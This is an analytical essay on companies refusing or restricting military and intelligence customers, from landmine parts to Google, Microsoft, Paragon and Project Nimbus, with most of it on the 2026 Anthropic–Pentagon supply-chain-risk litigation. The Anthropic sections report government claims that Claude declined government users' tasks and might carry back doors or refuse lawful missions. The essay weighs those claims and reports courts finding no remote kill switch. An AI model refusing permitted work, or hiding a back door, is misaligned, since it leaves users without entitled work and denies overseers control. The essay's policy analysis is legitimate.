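An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or pulls a tripwire, and older types can stay dangerous for decades after a war. In the 1990s, campaigners for a worldwide ban put pressure on the companies that supplied parts for American mines. No single company made a whole mine. The Pentagon hired a main contractor, which bought components from many other companies, and some of these components were also used in pagers and refrigerators.

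The electronics company Motorola learned from a film shot in Cambodia in 1995 that one of its chips was in a Chinese mine. The film showed a Khmer Rouge guerrilla unscrewing the mine's cap, revealing the chip inside. In May 1996, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch told Motorola that its parts were also in two American mine systems, and the company's own audit confirmed this, according to the group's report *Exposing the Source* (1997). In July, Motorola promised to "do everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling any part intended for an antipersonnel mine, and it sent its plants a 40-page manual on the new policy.

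Motorola had no contract term limiting how the Pentagon used its products, so it limited its own sales. The word "knowingly" also left a large gap, because a mine maker could still buy an ordinary chip from a distributor.

Human Rights Watch identified 47 companies involved in making mines, largely from invoices and other documents in a lawsuit over mine production, and asked each to renounce that work. Seventeen agreed, 17 declined and 13 didn't reply in writing. Several of those that agreed copied Motorola's wording. Plastic Products, a small company in Minnesota, told its customer that it would stop moulding mine parts and return the tools.

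The companies that declined gave various reasons. Vishay, which makes electronic components, said it "cannot control the end use" of its parts. Alliant Techsystems, which won $336 million in contracts for antipersonnel and antitank mines between 1985 and 1995, blamed governments that broke international law, not its own self-destructing mines. Raytheon no longer made mine components but generally did not renounce any line of business. Quantic Industries called these "political decisions", an answer much like the Pentagon's in 2026. In 2000 it adopted a policy like Motorola's, according to Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines*.

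The companies gave up very little by making the pledges. Human Rights Watch believed that nobody had produced antipersonnel mines in the United States since November 1996, and the Pentagon had no plans to buy more before 2005. The Pentagon therefore didn't have to find other suppliers, and no competitor gained any orders. According to Multinational Monitor, American stockpiles were full, and the campaign wanted to bind companies in future.

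*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that the United States never joined the treaty banning antipersonnel mines but had refrained from making new ones. In December 2025 the Pentagon ordered a review of its landmine policy, in a memo that Amnesty International USA describes as lifting the American prohibition on using the mines. If the Pentagon starts buying them again, component makers will have to decide whether to keep the promises they made in the 1990s.

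### Google and Project Maven

Google's executives knew what Project Maven was for when they took the contract in 2017, but many of their employees didn't. The company worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, an arrangement that The Intercept (2018) describes as an attempt to conceal Google's role. After the press reported the contract in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). On 1 June, Google told its staff that it would let the contract expire in March 2019.

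Google announced in 2018 that it wouldn't renew its Pentagon contract, but it didn't accuse the Pentagon of breaking any term. Employees had objected on ethical grounds, while management was at least partly protecting Google's reputation. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Google gave up more than the $9 million contract it had described to staff, because executives had hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year (The Intercept, 2019).

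A few days later Google published its AI principles, promising not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

The Pentagon kept using Google's algorithms, which labelled people and vehicles in drone video, after Google's contract ended. Another company took over maintaining them, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven. Google told employees in 2019 that the company taking over its work would run some of it on ordinary Google cloud computing. Despite thousands of protesters, the algorithms stayed in use until early 2020, when Apple bought the company maintaining them and stopped its Maven work.

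Google's departure had a greater effect on a second product, a map on which soldiers could see what the algorithms had found. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel running Maven, had wanted Google to build this sort of "Google Earth for war". In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson says that when Google left, Cukor flew to the data software company Palantir and asked it to build the display. Palantir had to be persuaded, because it wanted to analyse the data too. It then spent six months developing a pilot in competition with other companies. Wildeford's claim that analysts lost promised tools when Google quit therefore seems fair for the map but too strong for the algorithms.

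Palantir gained most from Google's exit. Its business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life". The pilot became Maven Smart System. In 2022 an American army corps used it to send Ukraine the locations of possible targets, as many as 267 in one day. Kraus adds that Microsoft and Amazon were also happy to take Google's place.

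One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a mistaken American drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul. Maven had no part in the strike, and he argued that the civilians would have lived if the project hadn't been delayed. His claim is hard to judge because Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, and nobody can say how good it would have been by then without the delay. But he has a point that refusing can also lead to deaths, if the technology would have helped soldiers recognise civilians.

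In February 2025 Google dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. Google's *Responsible AI* cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead in AI. It also said that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the human rights language in the new principles "almost meaningless". The promises had lasted less than seven years, and Google could withdraw them without anyone's consent because it had made them to the public rather than a customer.

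### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store vast quantities of intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The newspaper had investigated with +972 Magazine and Local Call.

Unlike Google in 2018, Microsoft already had a rule on the subject. Nine days after the article, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review and said its standard terms of service prohibited using Azure to store calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with help from technical consultants.

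The investigators didn't open the unit's files. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company doesn't read customers' content in this kind of inquiry, because it has promised them privacy (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The review relied instead on Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, which showed how much storage Israel's defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services.

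Even so, the company found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. On 25 September it disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft couldn't access. Without those sources, Microsoft probably wouldn't have enforced its ban on mass surveillance, and it apparently hadn't done so until then.

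Because Microsoft ran the service, it could act seven weeks after the article without going to court. But Unit 8200 seems to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, according to Guardian extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer the calls to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military replied to the Guardian, so it isn't certain that the data went there. Amazon's cloud would have been a convenient choice because the Israeli military already kept intelligence data there, as the digital rights group EFF points out.

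Microsoft kept most of its Israeli business, including its cybersecurity work. No Azure for Apartheid, which had protested at the company, told The Verge that "the vast majority" of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military was intact. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and others asked Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses by Israeli government bodies (Human Rights Watch, *Palestine*, 2025).

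The Israeli military could fairly object that Microsoft withdrew a service during a war without seeing the data involved. But Microsoft could hardly have inspected the data without breaking its privacy commitment to the military. A cloud company that respects its customers' privacy will usually have to act on incomplete evidence or leave its terms unenforced.

### Paragon and Italy

Paragon Solutions is an Israeli company that sells Graphite, a program for breaking into phones and reading their messages. Its customers in Italy were the country's foreign and domestic intelligence agencies, AISE and AISI. Their contract explicitly barred them from using Graphite against journalists and human rights activists, according to L'Indipendente's *Attivisti sorvegliati e giornalisti spiati dallo Stato italiano* (2025).

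WhatsApp exposed the case. It noticed suspicious activity in October 2024, fixed the weakness that December, and on 31 January 2025 notified seven Italian users that they might have been targets. Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the news site Fanpage, received a warning. Italy's parliamentary intelligence committee, COPASIR, opened an inquiry.

Paragon and Italy disagree about who ended the contracts. Paragon says it offered the Italian government and parliament a way to check whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and that it cancelled the contracts after the authorities declined (LaPresse's *Spyware, Paragon contract with Italy cancelled over Cancellato case* (2025)). Ten days later, it added that it had ended the relationship over "suspected misuse" beyond the contract's conditions (LaPresse's *Spyware case, Paragon* (2025)).

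The intelligence agencies gave the committee a different account. They said that they and Paragon suspended the use of Graphite on 14 February because of the public uproar, and that the agencies then decided to end the contract (Il Sole 24 Ore's *What is the Paragon case and what is happening*). The termination document was dated 12 April (Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case*). After Paragon's statement in June, unnamed government sources gave a third account, that the decision was mutual. They also said that the department overseeing the agencies had refused to let Paragon check the logs because doing so would have exposed confidential information (TechCrunch's *Paragon says it canceled contracts with Italy over government's refusal to investigate*).

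Both sides had reason to claim the decision, since a spyware company wants to look strict about abuse and a government doesn't want to seem to have been dropped by a foreign supplier. Paragon made its claim only after the committee had published its findings, about two months after the termination document. Most likely, the two sides agreed to stop in February and each later described the ending in the way that suited it.

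They also disagree about the most important facts. COPASIR's *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025) describes visits to both agencies on 7 May, when committee members searched Graphite's database and audit log themselves. They found no unlawful use in the cases they examined and no sign that either agency had targeted Cancellato. The privacy group Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee (COPASIR) report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) questions whether the committee should have trusted what the system displayed.

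A week after the committee published its findings, the Canadian research group Citizen Lab reported that someone had targeted two more European journalists with Paragon spyware. One was Cancellato's colleague Ciro Pellegrino (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Paragon spyware allegedly found on more European journalists' devices amid growing scandal* (2025)). The finding makes it harder to treat the warning to Cancellato as a mistake, though it doesn't prove that an Italian agency was responsible.

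The case also shows how a buyer can read a ban narrowly. The agencies used Graphite on activists from Mediterranea Saving Humans, a group that rescues migrants at sea. According to International IDEA (2025), the committee considered this lawful because the agencies suspected the activists of assisting illegal immigration and weren't targeting them for their human rights work. The agencies broke the contract if it banned all spying on human rights activists, but they may have complied if it only banned spying on them because of their activism.

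AISI lost Graphite months early. Its contract would otherwise have run until 7 November 2025, according to TechCrunch's *Italian lawmakers say Italy used spyware to target phones of immigration activists*. It isn't clear what the agencies used instead, or whether another spyware company gained business.

### How did Israel prevent a cut-off in advance?

Israel's government seems to have anticipated a decision like Microsoft's four years before it happened. In 2021 it signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Google and Amazon for cloud computing and AI services. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call obtained leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, and described them in an article that The Wire republished as *No restrictions and a secret wink*.

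According to the documents, Google and Amazon may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaks their terms of service or the companies later change their policies. If they cut Israel off, they would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service it likes, so long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

This resembles the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon later demanded from AI companies, but the reported Nimbus terms would also stop Google or Amazon from withdrawing services if they changed their minds, as Microsoft did in September 2025.

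The officials who drafted the contract worried that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might push the companies to withdraw. This was a sensible concern, since the government was about to move its military's data onto the companies' servers. The officials also reportedly required Google and Amazon to send coded payments if a foreign court secretly ordered them to hand over Israeli data. For an order from the United States, whose dialling code is +1, the payment would be 1,000 shekels.

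Google and Amazon didn't confirm the restrictions. Google declined to specify which Israeli demands it had accepted. It said that it had always been clear about the terms of service and acceptable use policy governing Nimbus, and that "nothing has changed". But according to a government memo, the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract's, which is hard to reconcile with Google's statement. Amazon said that it doesn't discuss customers without their consent and has no "visibility into their workloads". Both companies denied that they evade legal orders. The Finance Ministry called the agreements confidential but confirmed that the companies had "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests".

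In its 2018 principles, Google publicly promised not to provide technology for surveillance that violated international norms, and that promise still stood when it signed the Nimbus contract with Israel in 2021. If the leaked terms are accurate, the principles restricted Google less than they appeared to, because it could refuse to design such a surveillance system for Israel but had apparently given up the right to stop Israel from building one on Google's cloud.

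The Wire reports that Google and Amazon beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept these terms. Microsoft worked for Israel under separate agreements, so it could still enforce its own terms in 2025. A company that wants to keep the right to cut off a military customer may therefore lose the business before any dispute begins.

### Does refusal only move the work elsewhere?

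Project Maven is the best evidence that refusing is futile. Within a few years of Google's exit, the Pentagon had a better system from a more willing supplier, and by 2025 Google had dropped its objection. The Microsoft case may turn out similarly if the intercepted calls are now on Amazon's servers.

Moving the work still causes the customer some difficulty. The Maven project had to restart work on its display, and Unit 8200 had to move a huge archive quickly, though neither difficulty seems to have been crippling. The Nimbus terms are stronger evidence that the threat of refusal matters, because Israeli officials wouldn't have demanded penalties for a cut-off if they had thought changing suppliers would be easy. But those terms also show that a large customer can use its buying power to remove the threat.

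The evidence that refusals set norms is mixed. Motorola's pledge was followed by 16 others within a year, and the smaller companies in particular seemed to be following its moral lead. But that norm spread when there were no orders to turn down, whereas Google's promises did not last as the military market grew. Manson told Hendrix that protests against AI in war have since diminished, partly because companies let employees who object work in other departments.

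Refusals can also inform the public, though journalists and employees had usually done most of this before the company acted. Microsoft's decision added confirmation of parts of the Guardian's account from a supplier with its own records. But publicity can also lead to more secrecy, as may have happened with Project Maven after protest made it famous. Kraus writes that the project became exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets Americans ask for government records, not long after the controversy over Google.

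Some companies may refuse because they don't want to take part, whatever the customer does next. Plastic Products couldn't have expected to stop the Pentagon from buying mines when it offered to send back its tools. The fact that another supplier will do the work is no objection to that kind of refusal, but it is a much stronger objection when a company says it is protecting the people affected, because the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded are no better off if the recordings are on Amazon's cloud instead of Microsoft's.

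## How was the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic decided?

In the Maven and Azure cases, the supplier withdrew at least in part. Anthropic wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon, but the Pentagon cut it off. Hegseth blacklisted the company under two laws, so it sued in two courts. It won in San Francisco but lost in Washington by two votes to one, and Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain.

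### How did the relationship break down?

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out the undisputed history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed the agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million.

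Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, yet the Pentagon didn't identify the company as a possible supply chain risk until March 2026.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon demanded that it be available there "for all lawful uses". Anthropic conceded everything except the two bans. From early December, Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Besides its arguments about reliability and ethics, Anthropic had a practical worry that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

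Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" memo on 9 January 2026. In one heading, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". Michael presumably had less room to compromise after that. Later that month, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against democracies abusing AI.

### What happened over Venezuela?

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic put press reports into the court record which said it had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. He thought the existing contract clearly permitted that use, and wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether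 Anthropic would make its software stop working.

Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei confirmed to it that the company did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

The two courts described the episode differently. Lin noted that nobody had established what the executive was worried about, which could have been the morality of the mission or just Claude's ability to do the job. She also noted that Michael hadn't identified any attempt to stop the use. The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) described a dispute over whether Anthropic's bans covered an ongoing operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

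The evidence is weak, since it consists of a remark that reached the Pentagon through a software vendor. But the Pentagon's alarm is understandable, because an officer who hears that a supplier is asking about a mission will wonder what the supplier might do if it dislikes the answer.

### The ultimatum

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but added that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, stated that he said nothing about the models being unsafe or compromised, and her account is undisputed. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act.

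Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access.

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He accused the company of trying to force the military to obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution". A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban covered even work unrelated to military contracts, such as an army boot supplier using Claude to write advertisements.

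The formal determination, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, was narrower. It excluded Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems, including products supplied through other contractors. Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove the products.

The negotiations hadn't quite ended, though. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

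### What were the government's reasons?

Michael had set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. His main concern was control. An AI model is a "black box", meaning nobody can read its rules the way an engineer reads ordinary program code, so it could contain hidden biases or a back door. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also thought the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

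The rest of the memo was about Anthropic's conduct. Michael wrote that the risk had begun as a potentially manageable business problem and had grown during the negotiations. Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and, in his view, had asked for an approval role in operations. He also accused it of using the talks for publicity and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The question about Claude's use in a live operation had made this worse.

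Michael's argument applies even if Anthropic isn't malicious. If a headquarters uses Claude to sort reports of incoming missiles, and the model declines a request because it resembles something Anthropic trained it to avoid, the headquarters is in the same danger whatever Anthropic's motives. A military that can choose between suppliers has good reason to prefer one with no declared objections to lawful missions. In a statement for AFPI after the August ruling, Joel Thayer called this problem "operational uncertainty" and argued that Lin had given it too little weight.

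In San Francisco, Anthropic answered the technical claims with evidence that the government didn't rebut. The company has no access to a Claude model once it is deployed, and the model doesn't change by itself. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision.

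By August the government had backed away from the claim about back doors. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. According to Lin, the only remaining factor unique to Anthropic was that the Pentagon didn't trust the company.

### Why did two courts hear the case?

Hegseth relied on two similar statutes, but Congress set different rules for challenging designations under each. A supplier can challenge a designation under the 2018 law only in the D.C. Circuit and must file within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The older law has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation in an ordinary federal court in San Francisco. It filed both cases on 9 March.

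| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A provision Congress enacted over the security of the Pentagon's own systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, for federal agencies generally |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
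| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Under either law, the head of the agency has to determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available.

The two rulings applied differently worded definitions, so their conclusions about whether Anthropic met them are compatible. A court can find that Anthropic isn't a likely saboteur working for an adversary and still leave open whether it is a "person" who might "manipulate" a product. The appeals court's majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older law's narrower definition. The rulings conflict on why Hegseth acted, because Lin found that he was punishing Anthropic for its criticism and the majority found that he wasn't.

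### The ruling in San Francisco

Lin first granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the government's measures while the case continued. She found no support in the statute for the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential adversary in this way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026).

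Her final ruling on 27 August went against the government on nearly everything. She held that Anthropic didn't meet the older law's definition of a supply chain risk. Congress had passed that law in response to fears of attacks on military networks, and the Pentagon's own instructions from 2012 described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She also found that nothing in the law allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors.

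Lin also ruled that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by acting without giving Anthropic a chance to respond, and the First Amendment by retaliating against the company's speech. Anthropic lost a separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

On retaliation, Lin thought officials had not acted as if they genuinely feared that Anthropic would sabotage its own software. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant that Claude was essential to national security. Michael was still negotiating after the designation. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cybersecurity.

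The Pentagon's position is partly defensible. A military can need a product and distrust its maker at the same time, and the need makes the distrust more serious. Michael's email also makes sense if the Pentagon believed that agreeing on terms would remove the risk. But in that case the Pentagon was worried about a contract term, which is a very different concern from the "hostile party" with possible back doors that he had described two days earlier.

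An early Lawfare analysis accepted that Claude gave some real cause for concern about its supplier's reliability, but suggested that Hegseth's public statements might have doomed the government's case. The statements did a good deal of damage in San Francisco, where Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", a word Hegseth had used in his post.

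### How did the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"?

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. According to MeriTalk, the two early rulings meant that military contractors couldn't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and that civilian agencies could keep working with Anthropic.

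Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the statute. Anthropic argued that the court should interpret the word in light of the terms near it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On that reading, the law covers hostile states and other bad actors, but not an American company with no ties to them.

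According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority used neutral definitions, taking "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Under these definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and denies government users a function when Claude declines their requests for those tasks. The majority accepted that Anthropic did this "with noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on what the company does, not why it does it.

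The statute's wording gives this reading some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item on the list and wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary".

The definition covers too much. Flexera, the program that was supposed to block extra users of the Navy's 3D software, would have "manipulated" that software to "deny" its use to the 21st person. Almost any licence control or content filter would also fit the definition. The other requirements narrow the law somewhat, because the agency still has to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security. But judges tend to defer to the Pentagon on that question, as the majority did here.

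The majority also relied on past incidents, saying that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped the model from performing government users' tasks. The best-documented case was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, so it gives the Pentagon fairly little evidence about Claude Gov.

The majority's reasoning also doesn't fully fit the dispute that led to the designation. The two bans were contract terms, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The majority's argument is mostly about training, which is a separate way of limiting a model. But a company that thinks a use is wrong could easily train its next model to refuse it, and the majority treated that possibility as a risk the Pentagon didn't have to accept.

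### Why didn't the lack of a kill switch settle it?

Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". If so, the company can't turn off a delivered model during a battle.

The majority answered that the Pentagon will need newer models and can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May, saying AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Anthropic trains each new version and can change its behaviour before delivery, so the majority thought the Pentagon was entitled to consider the models it would receive next year as well as those it already had.

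An army can keep using an old truck for 20 years, but an old AI model soon falls behind the models the army's opponents use. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic has no control.

It is less convincing as a reason why the Pentagon had to exclude the company. The Pentagon tests each new version and can reject it, though a model may pass every test and still refuse an unusual request in the field. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that is true of every developer's models, as the government had conceded in San Francisco. Anthropic differed from other developers in having told the Pentagon which uses it objected to.

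Lin had found nothing in the record about what less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered, but the majority accepted that Hegseth wanted "a clean break" and that he didn't have to examine every contractor's every use of Claude. Hegseth had skipped advance notice, citing urgency, but the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March and considered the company's reply. It reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision (Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The majority also held that any error over notice was harmless, because the company had since made its arguments and lost.

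### Was it retaliation for speech?

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning. The judges agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion was a serious action, but they found no causal link between the two.

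The majority's argument was about timing. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January 2026, and acted only when the talks collapsed over the "all lawful uses" term. The majority conceded that Hegseth's post contained "pungent statements", including remarks about "virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology", but concluded that, despite its insults, the post was about Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

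The timing is good evidence that the Pentagon was willing to tolerate Anthropic's general views on AI. It doesn't separate the effect of the company's refusal from that of its public criticism of the Pentagon, because both reached a critical point in the same week. The fact hardest to reconcile with the majority's conclusion is that Michael, in his memo, listed Anthropic's behaviour in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. Most likely the refusal was necessary for the designation, and anger at Anthropic's publicity helps explain why Trump and Hegseth went much further than cancelling a contract.

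### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. In September she based her dissent only on the statute and didn't decide the First Amendment question.

She used the same rules of interpretation as the majority and came to the opposite answer. In her view, the verbs around "manipulate" show that Congress meant deliberately subversive acts "carried out through deceptive means". The law's history also pointed to "nefarious actors". She concluded that it doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government happens to dislike. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse has this backwards. Its summary states that she thought Anthropic did fall within the definition, apparently because somebody left out a "not".)

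Henderson's distinction between open and hidden limits matters in practice. A saboteur succeeds because the victim doesn't know what is wrong with the product. But a buyer who reads a ban in a contract can plan around it, negotiate or, as the Pentagon did, go to another supplier.

The Pentagon could reply that an openly stated ban may still be unclear in some cases. The contract might prohibit mass surveillance of Americans without settling whether a search through 10,000 phone records counts, and an analyst may learn the supplier's view only in the middle of an investigation. This is a real problem, but it is an ordinary one in interpreting contracts, and the statute would have to be read very broadly to treat it as sabotage or something close to it.

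She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. Under the majority's reading, a contractor poses a "certainty of manipulating" a product as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

Several commentators have sided with her. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association, thinks the decision turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way to pressure suppliers. CCIA wasn't neutral, since it had joined the trade associations' brief for Anthropic. The September opinion lists 15 briefs on Anthropic's side and only Thayer's on the government's, though the number of briefs isn't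 evidence about what a statute means.

### What may the Pentagon do now?

The D.C. Circuit decided that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier like Anthropic under the 2018 law. It didn't rule that suppliers may not set such terms, so an AI developer can still offer its model to the military with a list of forbidden uses. Nobody had asked either court to declare Anthropic's two bans unlawful, and neither court ordered Anthropic to drop them or to supply Claude without them.

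The Pentagon could have refused the offer without this ruling. Lin herself wrote that it was free to choose its AI vendors. The designation also lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of the work other companies do for it. For example, a shipbuilder that uses Claude to write maintenance software for the Navy and is happy with Anthropic's terms would have to stop, even though the Navy never agreed to those terms and the software has nothing to do with weapons or surveillance.

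The designation makes insisting on a limit much more expensive. A company that loses a $200 million agreement can probably find other customers. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters. The company has an interest in giving a high figure, but losses well beyond the original contract are plausible because many large companies do at least some work for the Pentagon.

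The August ruling still protects Anthropic from the broadest measures. Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings with the company. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the three-judge panel had let the Pentagon act without any prior process and had overlooked straightforward evidence of retaliation (Constantin (2026), *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It also warned that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials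 and a group of Catholic theologians filed in support of Anthropic (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

The court hadn't announced a decision on the petition by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the September ruling may not last.

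A win might come too late for Anthropic to regain its old position at the Pentagon. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said about 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

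## What limits remain in military AI contracts signed since?

The companies that took over Anthropic's classified work agreed to let the Pentagon use their technology for lawful purposes. OpenAI published part of its contract, which contains limits, though most follow existing law and policy. For any stricter limits, the company relies mainly on running the model itself.

### OpenAI's clauses

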